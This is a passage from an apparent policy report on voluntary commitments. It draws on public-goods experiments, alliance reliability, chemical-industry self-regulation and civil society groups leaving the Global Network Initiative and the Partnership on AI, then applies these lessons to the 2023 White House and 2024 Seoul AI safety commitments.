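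Other experiments suggest that people exploit the order of moves less than Varian's model predicts. In *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2010), players of his game could choose when to contribute, and they avoided the order in which the person who values the good most commits early to giving little. In *To lead or not to lead*, groups with voluntary leaders contributed more than groups with leaders appointed by the experimenters, and allowing members to contribute last did no harm. Students may dislike taking advantage of a partner, or fear that the partner will retaliate at his own expense. These results are weaker evidence about companies, because a board that answers to shareholders may have fewer scruples.

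### Giving in stages

Schelling's proposal to divide a large exchange into small ones did well in the laboratory, though apparently not for the reason he gave. Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007), in *Giving Little by Little*, gave each member of a three-person group six chips. Each chip was worth 10 cents to a player who kept it, or 5 cents to every member of the group if the player put it into a common fund. Once the fund held 12 chips, each member received 70 cents, including a 10-cent completion bonus.

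Each player ended with 60 cents if nobody gave and 90 cents if everyone gave four chips. But a player with only one chance to give would add at most two chips to complete the fund, because two chips cost 20 cents and returned 10 cents plus the bonus. If all three players gave two chips, the fund would still be six chips short, so theory predicts that nobody gives.

With four rounds, each player could give one chip per round and stop if anyone else stopped. A player who quit in the first round would end with 70 cents, and one who quit in the last round with 85, both less than the 90 cents from carrying on. Without the bonus, giving the final chip would cost 10 cents and return only 5, so players would have a reason to stop in the last round and, expecting that, in each earlier round too.

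Players gave significantly more over four rounds than in one, whether or not there was a bonus. They also gave about as much when the experimenters hid what the rest of the group had contributed. Players who can't see each other's contributions can't be building trust by testing each other. Duffy and colleagues concluded that neither Schelling's idea nor the later model based on the bonus could account for the result. People may give more just because they have more chances to give.

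Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, tested whether groups that began with an easier form of cooperation would go on to harder ones. Starting small didn't build greater trust or improve cooperation. Starting AI cooperation with something easy may still be worthwhile for what it achieves or teaches, but these two experiments give little reason to expect it to build trust.

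Whether parties can take back what they have given also makes a difference. Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, had groups build up a shared stock over time. In one version players could withdraw from the stock, and in the other their contributions were permanent. Groups built less when withdrawal was possible, as theory predicted, because adding to the stock may only give others more to take. In both versions they built too little and too slowly, but they did better than theory predicts for selfish players who respond only to the current size of the stock.

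A safety policy that a company can rewrite is more like a contribution that can be withdrawn, while published safety research is more like a permanent one, because rivals keep the benefit whatever its author does next.

### Pledges, reviews and conditional offers

The 2015 Paris climate agreement asks countries to choose their own pledges, which are then reviewed. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016), players first chose a target for their group, then announced what each would give, and finally decided what to contribute. Some groups also had a review, in which players could express approval or disapproval of one another. In slides for a symposium at the Collège de France (2015), Barrett explained that the outcome was uncertain because such a review is cheap talk in theory, meaning that it costs nothing and binds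 nobody, but earlier experiments had shown that people respond to social feedback.

The review affected targets and pledges more than actual contributions. Where it raised average contributions, the effect was small. Cherry and colleagues also found that pledges followed by review did not improve cooperation, though they thought the process might act as a safeguard. Experimenters have had better results with a stricter design in which the whole group must accept the set of pledges, perhaps because this lets willing players learn about their partners without risk.

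AI companies could likewise promise one thing at a summit and do another afterwards. But unlike the students, they face consequences such as investigations by journalists, resignations by staff and questions from regulators. These consequences are likely to matter most when outsiders can check a company's conduct as easily as they can read its pledge.

Offers that depend on what others do fared better. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) describes a mechanism in which each participant names a number and agrees to contribute if at least that many people contribute in total. In the three-developer example, pausing costs a developer 4 and each pause is worth 3 to everyone. A can safely offer to pause if at least two developers, including itself, do so, because it then earns at least 2. If all three make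 that offer, all three pause.

Reischmann and Oechssler proved that if participants make only safe offers of this kind and keep adjusting them to improve their own results, every stable outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Such an outcome can still leave someone out. If A and B pause while C stays out, the outcome is efficient because C would lose 1 by joining. In *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (2015), Reischmann reported an earlier experiment with a similar mechanism, in which subjects contributed significantly more than when they could make only unconditional contributions.

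In these experiments, the rules turned each offer into a contribution as soon as its condition was met, and nobody could back out. Two developers that each promised to pause if the other did would themselves have to make those promises binding and find someone to judge whether each had paused.

### Agreements at the deadline

Negotiators often settle at the last moment. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) had pairs of subjects bargain within a fixed time and found that agreements bunched near the end. The bargaining conditions affected what the pairs agreed to much more than when they agreed. Williams (1983) found a similar pattern in one sample of court cases, where 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial.

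One explanation is that a party able to make the final offer leaves the other with a choice between that offer and nothing. If neither side loses anything by waiting, both wait to make that offer and may run out of time. A shorter deadline doesn't necessarily make either side more generous. In *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* (2019), first proposals, concessions and settlements were very similar whatever the time pressure, although it did affect which type of agreement the players reached.

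A company that has not signed a code a week before the deadline may still be quite willing to sign it. Not having signed is stronger evidence of unwillingness once the date has passed. Deadlines also need enforcement. A court trial begins whether or not the parties are ready, but officials who want many signatures can usually keep the list open, and companies know this.

### How often states honour alliances

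Military alliances are a useful comparison for if-then commitments because each ally promises to do something expensive if a stated event occurs. Estimates of how often states keep these promises range from about a quarter to three quarters of the time, mostly because researchers have counted different things.

Early counts found that states could expect their allies to join them in a war only about 25% of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, objected that some treaties applied only to a particular enemy or region, and many did not oblige an ally to fight at all. They compared what each state did with what its treaty required and found that states had kept their word 74.5% of the time.

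Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extended the data to cover 1816 to 2003, and the share of commitments honoured fell to 50%. Most of the difference comes from the added years, since states honoured 66% of their commitments before 1945 and only 22% afterwards. They also honoured 74% of offensive alliances but only 41% of defence pacts. A likely reason is that governments tend to sign an offensive alliance with a particular war in view, whereas a defence pact may not be invoked until the people who signed it have left office. AI companies' if-then commitments are more like defence pacts, though the wait before they are invoked is likely to be years rather than decades.

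The low figure for recent decades may understate how reliable alliances are. A study cited by FFI, the Norwegian defence research institute, found that the United States had fulfilled none of its alliance commitments since the Second World War. Yet most of those alliances have lasted, and many countries still plan their defence around them. Part of the explanation may be that these counts include an alliance only when a war breaks out, so a promise believable enough to deter an attack is never recorded as kept. An enemy is also most likely to attack when it expects the ally to stay away, so the wars on record probably overrepresent weak promises.

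For AI, the bias could be in the opposite direction. Many commitments are untested because no model has yet reached the capability that would make them hard to keep. Counting these commitments as kept would make companies look more reliable than the evidence shows.

*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) examines why states break their alliance promises. Leeds reasoned that governments avoid promises they don't expect to keep, so they should usually break one only when circumstances have changed or when doing so would do them little harm. Data from 1816 to 1944 fitted this. Changes in a state's power or in how it made policy strongly predicted violations, and major powers and nondemocratic states broke their treaties more often. Researchers disagree about the importance of democracy. Nieman and Gibler, writing for IGCC, a University of California institute that studies international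 conflict, attribute reliability to geopolitical circumstances and opportunities to renege.

### Why partners leave

States also end alliances before anyone tests them. Leeds and Savun (2007), in *Terminating Alliances*, found that states were more likely to end an alliance early when its value to a member had changed, for example after a shift in power, a change in the member's political institutions or a new alliance with another state. Between 1919 and 2001, nondemocratic states also tended to end bilateral alliances early after a change in the groups that supported their leaders, but such changes had no effect in democracies. A company is closer to a nondemocratic state in this respect, because a new owner or chief executive can often drop a policy without persuading many other people.

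Withdrawals from international organisations follow a similar pattern. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2019) examined 493 organisations since 1945. They found that geopolitics, including how far a state's preferences had moved from those of other members and whether others had already left, explained withdrawals better than nationalism did. In a later brief, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), they counted 488 exits since 1914. Many departing states wanted the organisation to change, and exits were often costly and temporary.

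Losing one member seldom ends an organisation, and may even strengthen it by prompting reform. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* argues that the risk is greater when a larger share of the members leaves, or when a key member does, such as the dominant power in a region. A coalition of frontier developers is so small that every company in it is arguably a key member. A civil society group that leaves a body with a hundred members has less direct effect.

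Parties in a coalition government constantly face this choice, since they can often bring the government down whenever they like. In *Coalition Termination and the Strategic Timing of Parliamentary Elections* (1995), Lupia and Strøm modelled why they often don't. Suppose two parties divide ten ministries six to four, and each would lose the equivalent of one ministry by fighting an election. The smaller party rises in the polls and now expects an election to give it seven ministries and its partner three. After that loss, the election would be worth six ministries to the smaller party and two to the larger. Both would do better to skip the election and divide the ministries seven to three in the smaller party's favour.

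In Lupia and Strøm's model, an outside shock need not end a coalition, and a party with good prospects at the polls won't always call an election. Party leaders weigh what their partners will offer, what the rules allow and how voters will react. Later data from 15 countries gave the model qualified support.

When a member's interests change, it often tries to renegotiate before it leaves, so partners in an AI coalition may have time to adjust the terms. But the two parties had ministries to trade, and AI coalitions may have no equivalent. When a safety pledge no longer suits a company, its partners may have nothing it wants except a weaker pledge. A campaign group that loses faith in a joint body may want only the reform that the companies refuse.

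### High compliance and shallow promises

By the 1990s many scholars were optimistic about international agreements. They thought states generally kept them with little enforcement, and that the remaining failures called for help and clearer rules rather than punishment. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance was high but rejected the optimistic conclusion. They argued that states often comply because they write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. A treaty's depth is the size of the change it requires.

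Shallow agreements need little enforcement because members gain little by breaking them. In the example of the three developers, a company gains 1 by breaking a promise to pause for a year. If the pause lasts only a day and every gain and loss shrinks in proportion, the company gains less than 0.003. Bad publicity could easily outweigh that, but a one-day pause would achieve almost nothing. Enforcing the year-long pause would take a penalty more than 300 times as large. So a good record on easy promises gives little reason to expect the same methods to work for hard ones.

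An agreement that changed little can have a higher compliance rate than one that changed more. Suppose ten companies promise to publish their safety tests, and nine already do. If the tenth starts to, compliance is 100% and one company has changed its conduct. Suppose instead that ten companies promise a delay that none of them would otherwise have made, and six carry it out. Six companies have then changed their conduct, but compliance is 60%.

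The 74.5% figure for alliances measures how often states kept to the letter of their treaties, and a state that wants to be reliable can write a treaty that requires very little. A narrow promise is still useful, since an ally who knows exactly what to expect can plan for it.

Downs and colleagues do not show that every well-kept agreement is shallow. Judging whether a particular agreement is shallow requires knowing what its members would have done without it, which is usually the hardest thing to establish. Barrett's slides raise the same problem for the Paris Agreement, because even after years of waiting, nobody will be able to observe what would have happened without it.

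### The chemical industry's pact

American chemical companies come closer to providing that comparison, because some joined a voluntary safety programme while others stayed out. Their trade association started the programme, Responsible Care, in 1989, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes it as a response to the industry's poor public image. Jennifer Nash writes in a chapter for the National Academies that trade associations have begun policing their members only in industries that the public thinks dangerous or untrustworthy.

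King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members and non-members of a self-regulation programme using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. Companies with worse records were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The programme had no explicit penalties for members that fell short, and King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to sustain without such penalties.

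Lenox describes three weaknesses that could produce this result. The worst performers have the most to gain from a respectable label (adverse selection). Once a company has the label, it has less reason to make an effort (moral hazard). And good performers may free ride, since they benefit from any improvement in the industry's reputation whether or not they join.

The comparison does not prove that Responsible Care slowed its members' progress in cutting emissions. Members differed from non-members before they joined, and a company that signed up because it was in trouble might have improved slowly anyway. The programme also covered more than emissions. The industry as a whole was getting cleaner, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The industry replied that it had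 already replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

King later credited the research with helping to bring about such reforms. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, he wrote that successful programmes rely on outside pressure, from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, to discipline members. They also have impartial checks, often by third parties, and a forum in which members can revise the rules. The nuclear industry's programme had a regulator behind it, and Askell and colleagues' explanation for its better record fits King's point about outside pressure.

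AI developers share the chemical industry's main reason for a pact, since an accident at one company could turn the public against all of them. They also face the same temptation to substitute membership for effort. There are far fewer AI developers, which should make it easier for them to watch each other, but they compete much more directly over the activity a pact would restrain. A developer that delays its best model may lose the market to a rival, a risk that chemical companies did not face when they cut emissions. The record of Responsible Care is therefore probably too optimistic a guide to promises to delay models.

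King and Lenox could detect the programme's failure only because a law required members and non-members alike to report the same figures every year. AI safety has no such uniform reporting, and companies largely choose their own tests and decide how to describe the results. If nearly every frontier developer signs the same pledge, there will also be few non-members for comparison. The best remaining option is to compare what each company did before it signed with what it did once keeping the promise became expensive.

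## Civil society groups that left joint bodies with companies, 2013 and 2020

Campaign groups often sit on joint bodies with companies to check from the inside whether the companies keep their promises. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group that defends civil liberties online, did this for five years in the Global Network Initiative (GNI) before leaving in October 2013. Access Now, an international digital-rights group, left the Partnership on AI in October 2020 after about 17 months. Both groups gave written reasons when they joined and when they left.

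### Two responses to the same text

In 2006 human rights groups had little trust in internet companies. Yahoo had given the Chinese government data about the journalist Shi Tao, whom China then convicted, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine. That year, companies, rights groups, academics and investors began talks on what a company should do when a government asks it to censor or spy on its users. Amnesty International took part while running a campaign, with 60,000 supporters, against such companies. It intended to keep campaigning and backing US legislation during the talks, according to *Worldwide*, its press release from the time.

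GNI launched in October 2008. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ joins launch of Global Network Initiative* (2008) describes GNI's principles as guidelines for companies whose help governments want with censorship or surveillance. The founding companies, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, agreed to report on themselves, then let outside assessors review their policies, and finally let assessors examine how they had handled government requests. GNI could expel a company that fell short.

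Amnesty and EFF had been in the talks since 2006, and they objected to similar weaknesses in the final text. Amnesty refused to endorse it, explaining that vague wording left companies too many loopholes and that an endorsement would signal that GNI could adequately protect rights (Amnesty International, 2008). Amnesty offered to advise GNI from outside.

EFF signed, but sent a letter objecting that companies had not promised to tell users when handing their data to the police, could choose their own assessors, and could withhold documents from those assessors. It hoped to settle these points after joining. GNI went ahead with the agreed text, so neither refusing to sign nor signing under protest had improved it.

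### EFF leaves the Global Network Initiative

Over the next five years, EFF helped GNI organise opposition to a British surveillance bill, published a paper on how companies delete accounts and content, and shared technical analysis with other members.

In 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had leaked. The documents described secret programmes that collected users' communications from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook, all of them GNI members by then. Government orders usually barred the companies from admitting that the orders existed. Computerworld's *NSA surveillance revelations prompt EFF resignation from Global Network Initiative* reports that in September GNI asked 21 governments, including the American and British ones, to disclose their surveillance requests and let companies talk about them.

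EFF resigned on 10 October, arguing in its letter that GNI's most important work was its honest auditing of companies, which depended on the companies being frank with other members (EFF, 2013). The companies could no longer be frank about secret orders, and EFF doubted that even an independent auditor would uncover what the orders had made them do. EFF therefore could not keep signing joint statements that relied on what companies said about their own security.

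EFF's resignation protected its reputation more than it put pressure on anyone. EFF did not accuse the companies of bad faith, and it made no demand of GNI. It would not feel comfortable in GNI again until US surveillance was seriously reformed, which only the government could do. It planned to keep working with the companies directly, under its own name, and it supported the groups that chose to stay.

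GNI replied that it looked forward to working with EFF as an outside organization. It also said it had just admitted six new members and observers, including LinkedIn and the writers' group PEN America. European Digital Rights, an association of campaign groups, generally supported EFF's decision. Its members had discussed joining GNI in 2010 and found no support for the idea.

Some of what EFF wanted happened soon after it left. By 1 November, six companies, four of them GNI members, had asked Senate leaders for surveillance reform (Global Network Initiative, *GNI Applauds Tech Company Letter on Surveillance Reforms*, 2013). Later that month GNI signed a similar letter with civil society groups and trade associations (Global Network Initiative, *Civil Society Groups and Tech Companies Call for Surveillance Reform*, 2013). EFF's departure was probably not the cause, because GNI had already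 been asking governments for more openness and the companies had their own reasons to reassure customers.

In January 2014 the Global Network Initiative (GNI) published its first full assessments of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. *GNI Report Finds Google, Microsoft, and Yahoo Compliant* (2014) acknowledges that the assessors could not examine how the companies had responded to US national security requests, because American law barred them from disclosing anything about those requests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had predicted this limit three months earlier.

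The assessments also bore out EFF's 2008 complaint. Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments* points out that the companies had proposed the cases for review and had withheld some information as legally privileged or as trade secrets. The companies chose to withhold this information, in addition to what the government required them to keep secret. For five years EFF had tolerated the companies' right to withhold information, and it left when it could no longer ignore the government's secrecy.

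### The dispute over "compliance"

More groups left GNI in 2016 over changes it had made to attract new members. The Center for Business and Human Rights at New York University's Stern business school had spent a year pressing for more staff, more money and better assessments. In the spring of 2015, GNI's board removed the word "compliance" from its governing texts to make membership more appealing to telecoms companies. Assessors would instead judge whether a company was making a good-faith effort to apply the principles.

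In its resignation letter, *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership* (2016), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights objected that this was not a meaningful standard, since everyone already assumed that members were making an effort. The change may have been smaller in practice than it sounds, because the board had already relied partly on the three founding companies' good faith when it found them compliant in 2014.

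The centre also objected to the timing. The board had agreed the terms on which seven telecoms companies would join in March 2017, and let them attend as observers until then at a heavily reduced fee. The centre had wanted them to spend 2016 as observers with no terms fixed, while everyone worked out what GNI was for. It argued that once the companies had their terms, nobody would feel much urgency about reform. The centre said it would consider returning if GNI took up these questions (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Why We’re Leaving the Global Network Initiative*, 2016).

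The telecoms companies had gained easier terms by staying outside GNI until it wanted them to join, and a group that had been a member since 2013 could not prevent this. Human Rights in China (HRIC), a founding member, left that July. HRIC (2016) did not name a particular dispute, but stressed that meaningful compliance and rigorous accountability mattered more than ever.

### Access Now leaves the Partnership on AI

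Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to develop good practice in AI. Digital Watch's *Partnership on AI expands and launches initiatives* lists EFF among the groups that joined later, so EFF was still willing to take part in joint bodies with companies. The Partnership seldom revealed which members had contributed to a policy paper, so membership was perhaps less of a risk to a group's reputation than vouching for GNI's audits.

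Access Now joined the Partnership on AI on 15 May 2019 with eight other organisations, according to the Partnership's *New Partners To Strengthen Global Community of Practice* (2019). Access Now said it wanted to help write evidence-based policies and to create and enforce ways of holding people accountable for harm. It added that ethical principles could only be a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow.

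Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI on 13 October 2020. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society had a shrinking role, and that the Partnership had neither changed its member companies' attitudes nor persuaded them to consult civil society regularly. Members also disagreed too widely to produce anything Access Now could use. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other technologies that enable mass surveillance, and it accepted that the Partnership's work could never match that position. In the letter, it didn't mention any reform of the Partnership that it had proposed without success, so it is hard to tell how much it had tried to change things from inside.

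Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She said members had already made some small changes, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes. She declined to name the companies that had changed their practices on fairness and transparency. She said the Partnership had taken no position on facial recognition because it chose subjects where it could have the most effect.

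Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Partnership, were prominent sellers of facial recognition. In June 2020, during mass protests across the United States, both suspended sales of it to the police. The timing suggests that public anger moved them faster than the Partnership had. The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty and EFF were still members that October, and all three had led or supported campaigns to ban the technology. Membership had not stopped them from campaigning, which weakens the case that Access Now had to leave to speak freely. Access Now's stronger argument was that it could make better use of the time it spent on the Partnership.

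### When the threat of leaving works

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to a firm, organisation or country that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes voice more likely. A member who could easily leave has more influence when complaining, but may leave before complaining much.

Exit can do harm when an organisation loses little when people leave. *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) includes the example of Nigeria's railways, whose most demanding customers could switch to other transport. Their departure put little pressure on the railways and removed the people most likely to press for improvement. Hirschman writes that such departures leave voice "fatally weakened". A joint body that loses its strictest member while the companies keep their seats may likewise face less pressure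 to improve.

In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, the political scientist Scott Gehlbach treats leaving as a loss to both sides that an organisation's leaders can prevent by changing policy. Members who speak up get a share of what both sides gain by avoiding that loss. Suppose the companies in a joint body value a group's membership at 10 because it reassures the public. The group wants a reform that would leave the companies 6 worse off. Membership is worth 1 to the group without the reform and 8 with it, while working independently is worth 3.

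If the group leaves, it gets 3 and the companies lose 10. If the companies agree to the reform first, the group gets 8 and they lose only 6. Both sides prefer reform to the group leaving, so threatening to leave achieves more than leaving. The companies have reason to believe the threat, because the group gets 3 if it leaves and only 1 if it stays without the reform.

The threat to leave fails if membership without the reform is worth 4 to the group, because the companies know it will stay anyway. It also fails if the reform would leave the companies 12 worse off, since they would rather lose the group, or if they have no power to make the change.

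EFF objected mainly to government secrecy, which the companies could not lift. The reform Access Now wanted was probably too expensive for some companies, since a ban on facial recognition would have ended a business for them. The Partnership on AI also had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit or civic groups, so losing one hardly mattered. In both cases, a threat to leave would probably have achieved little.

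### What a name is worth before joining

Companies benefit from a group's name mostly when they announce that it has joined. In the example above, suppose that 7 of the 10 comes from the announcement and 3 from continued membership. Before joining, the group can ask for terms that cost the companies up to 10. After joining, it can threaten to leave, but this can win only terms that cost up to 3 plus the harm from bad publicity. A resignation that makes headlines might hurt companies more than a quiet refusal would have, so a group keeps some bargaining power after joining, though it can resign only once.

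It therefore makes sense to ask for the important terms before joining. In 2008 EFF already knew that assessors needed full access to company documents, but it signed without that guarantee and never got it. Access Now drew up a fuller list in 2014, asking for recommendations published company by company, a larger role for non-company members in choosing cases, and a public timetable with consequences for missing it. GNI's founders could have demanded all of this before the companies had their launch.

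Amnesty's experience suggests that one group's refusal may not be enough. The companies needed several respected groups to sign, but no particular one, and others were willing. If Amnesty and EFF had agreed to sign only together, their objections would have been harder to ignore, though each might have been tempted to accept a concession and sign alone.

Campaigners tried to use the same kind of leverage on Facebook's Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its content decisions. In July 2020, after Facebook delayed the Board's start until late autumn, Accountable Tech (2020) published an open letter from advocacy groups to five Board members. The groups urged them to demand real authority for the Board or publicly step down. The members' names were probably most valuable to Facebook then, because the Board had not yet issued any decisions.

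### The case for staying

Human Rights Watch, which had a seat on GNI's board, stayed after EFF left. The board received the full assessments, but the public version did not identify which company had done what. Human Rights Watch could therefore learn things that Access Now could not, and press companies on them directly. In one case, a government asked a company to block search results for a news story. The company asked for the legal basis, got no answer and left the results up. The assessors also told companies to consider human rights when buying other firms, and the companies had six months to report back to the board.

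Human Rights Watch (2014) acknowledged the limits of the assessments and proposed a way around some of them. Even if assessors could not see secrecy orders, they could ask whether a company was challenging them, protecting users by technical means and lobbying for reform. EFF could have made these checks a condition of staying, though it would still have been vouching for companies without knowing what the government had made them do.

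GNI's effect on the companies' conduct is uncertain. Human Rights Watch believed the companies had become much more systematic in resisting censorship, but it was defending its own decision to stay, and nobody had compared them with similar companies outside GNI. EFF's view is better evidence because it was resigning and had less reason to flatter. EFF gave initiatives like GNI much of the credit for companies' greater awareness of censorship and surveillance, and praised members for dealing quickly with human rights cases on their services.

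By staying on the board, Human Rights Watch also shared responsibility for finding companies "compliant" when the assessors had not seen their most controversial conduct. EFF had left to avoid giving that kind of endorsement.

About 18 months after EFF left, the board dropped "compliance", which fits Hirschman's warning about losing the strictest members. But the board's wish to attract the telecoms companies is enough to explain the change, and EFF might have lost the argument even if it had stayed.

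A civil society group that is unsure about a joint body could spend a year as an observer before deciding whether to join and before anyone fixes the terms, as the New York centre proposed for the telecoms companies. The group could see how the member companies behaved and decide what to ask for while they still wanted its name attached to the body.

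## The White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024

The first two large joint pledges on AI safety had no assessors, though even the Global Network Initiative sent them into its member companies. Companies made one to the White House, in three waves between July 2023 and July 2024, and the other to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

### Eight promises to the White House

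On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises. They would attack their own models to find dangerous abilities and bring in outsiders to do the same (red-teaming). They would share information about risks with each other and with governments, guard their model weights, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, study harms such as bias, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

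*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the full text of the White House commitments, limited them in two ways. Promises that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed on 12 September. Few of them were likely to build a model more powerful than GPT-4, and under the July wording a company that never did would have promised very little. The text they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), therefore covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. Other parts were looser than the July text. Companies would red-team "in a manner consistent with privacy laws,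 regulations and contractual obligations", and would test for the listed dangers only where they were relevant to the model.

Apple signed the White House commitments in July 2024, while it was preparing to release its Apple Intelligence features, according to Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI* (2024).

### A document and a date

Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would define thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below the thresholds.

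The Seoul commitment was an if-then commitment in which each company set its own thresholds. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies would take advice on thresholds from their home governments "as appropriate", and could change their approach if they published their reasons. The signatories also reaffirmed a list of good practices that closely follows the eight White House promises.

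Outsiders can easily see a missed deadline, but to recognize a broken promise to stop, they would need to know how dangerous a model was and whether the company had set its threshold sensibly. Governments might have helped by agreeing on thresholds themselves. At the end of the summit they promised to work on this in time for the French summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but the companies had to write their frameworks in the meantime.

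### Who met the Paris date

The deadline was 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. By then four more companies had joined the original sixteen, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, also keeps a list of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
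| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) | Magic |
| Published something less | IBM, Samsung | – |
| Published nothing | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, Minimax, Nvidia |

IBM had summarised its existing AI governance but had not set out a framework for severe risks. Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones.

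Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the deadline required nothing new of them. The other seven original signatories in the first row published theirs afterwards. This is fairly good evidence that the pledge had an effect, though some of the seven might have written a framework anyway.

Counting published documents overstates how fully the signatories complied. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, compared the frameworks with the Seoul text and found that most of the sixteen had not met every part of it. Its examples included Meta and xAI, although both had published documents. It viewed the coverage in the policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more favorably, which dealt with dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own.

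### Promising early to head off a law

In 2000 the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett used the example of pollution to model pre-emptive self-regulation, in which companies regulate themselves to avoid a law. Organising and lobbying for a law is expensive, so companies can prevent a campaign by giving people enough of what they want before it begins.

Suppose a law on safety testing would be worth 10 to the public and cost the companies 10. If campaigning for the law costs the public 4, the public gains 6 overall. If the companies instead volunteer testing that is worth 6 to the public and costs them 6, the public has no reason to campaign. It does as well as it would have by campaigning for the law, and the companies save 4.

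The bargain is bad for the public if the companies deliver only half of what they promised. The public then gets a payoff of 3 and may not learn of the shortfall until interest in a law has faded. The bargain is bad for the companies if officials are already writing the law, because the public no longer needs to campaign for it. The companies' promise then saves them money only if it persuades the officials to write a milder law.

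*How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, published by Resources, reports that Japanese businesses at first welcomed their industry's climate plan partly as a way to avoid mandatory rules, and that the possibility of a tax or cap on emissions later helped keep them to it. When European carmakers promised to cut emissions, the European Commission kept the right to propose a law if they fell short. Renée Cordes noted that, until the Commission proposed one, a company that missed its target risked only its public image.

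### Do the dates fit?

They fit the first wave badly. When the seven companies signed, the White House was already drafting an executive order on AI and planned to seek legislation. It announced both in the same fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The promises did not prevent the order, which President Biden issued at the end of October.

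The voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 may have made the executive order on AI milder. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) states that the order "built on" the commitments. But the administration was negotiating the commitments while drafting the order, so each could have influenced the other, and it is unclear whether the companies got a weaker order than they would have otherwise.

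The second wave fits better. The eight companies signed the day before executives from some of the largest developers met senators in private, during what Michigan Public's *These tech giants are at the White House today* (2023) called a flurry of legislative work. Congress could have bound the companies far more firmly than a president could, and it passed no general law on AI safety. Still, the announcement was a White House event, and Congress often fails to pass laws for reasons unrelated to companies' promises. Apple can hardly have been trying to prevent the executive order, since it signed nine months after the order was issued.

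Some signatories said they wanted a law. On the day of the first signing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed a licensing system for highly capable models. Claims Journal (2023) reported that smaller competitors feared such rules would favour OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which could more easily afford to comply. A market leader may therefore make promises early to influence a law it expects to gain from, rather than to prevent one.

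The dates better fit a simpler explanation, that the White House wanted something in place while it worked on rules. In September 2023 it described the promises as "an important bridge to government action" (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The promises also end once regulation arrives, which supports the same explanation.

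At Seoul, the companies had little legislation to prevent. The British government then preferred voluntary measures, and the European Union gave its AI Act final approval the same day the companies signed. Several people who welcomed the pledge in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) also expected laws to follow. They included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI.

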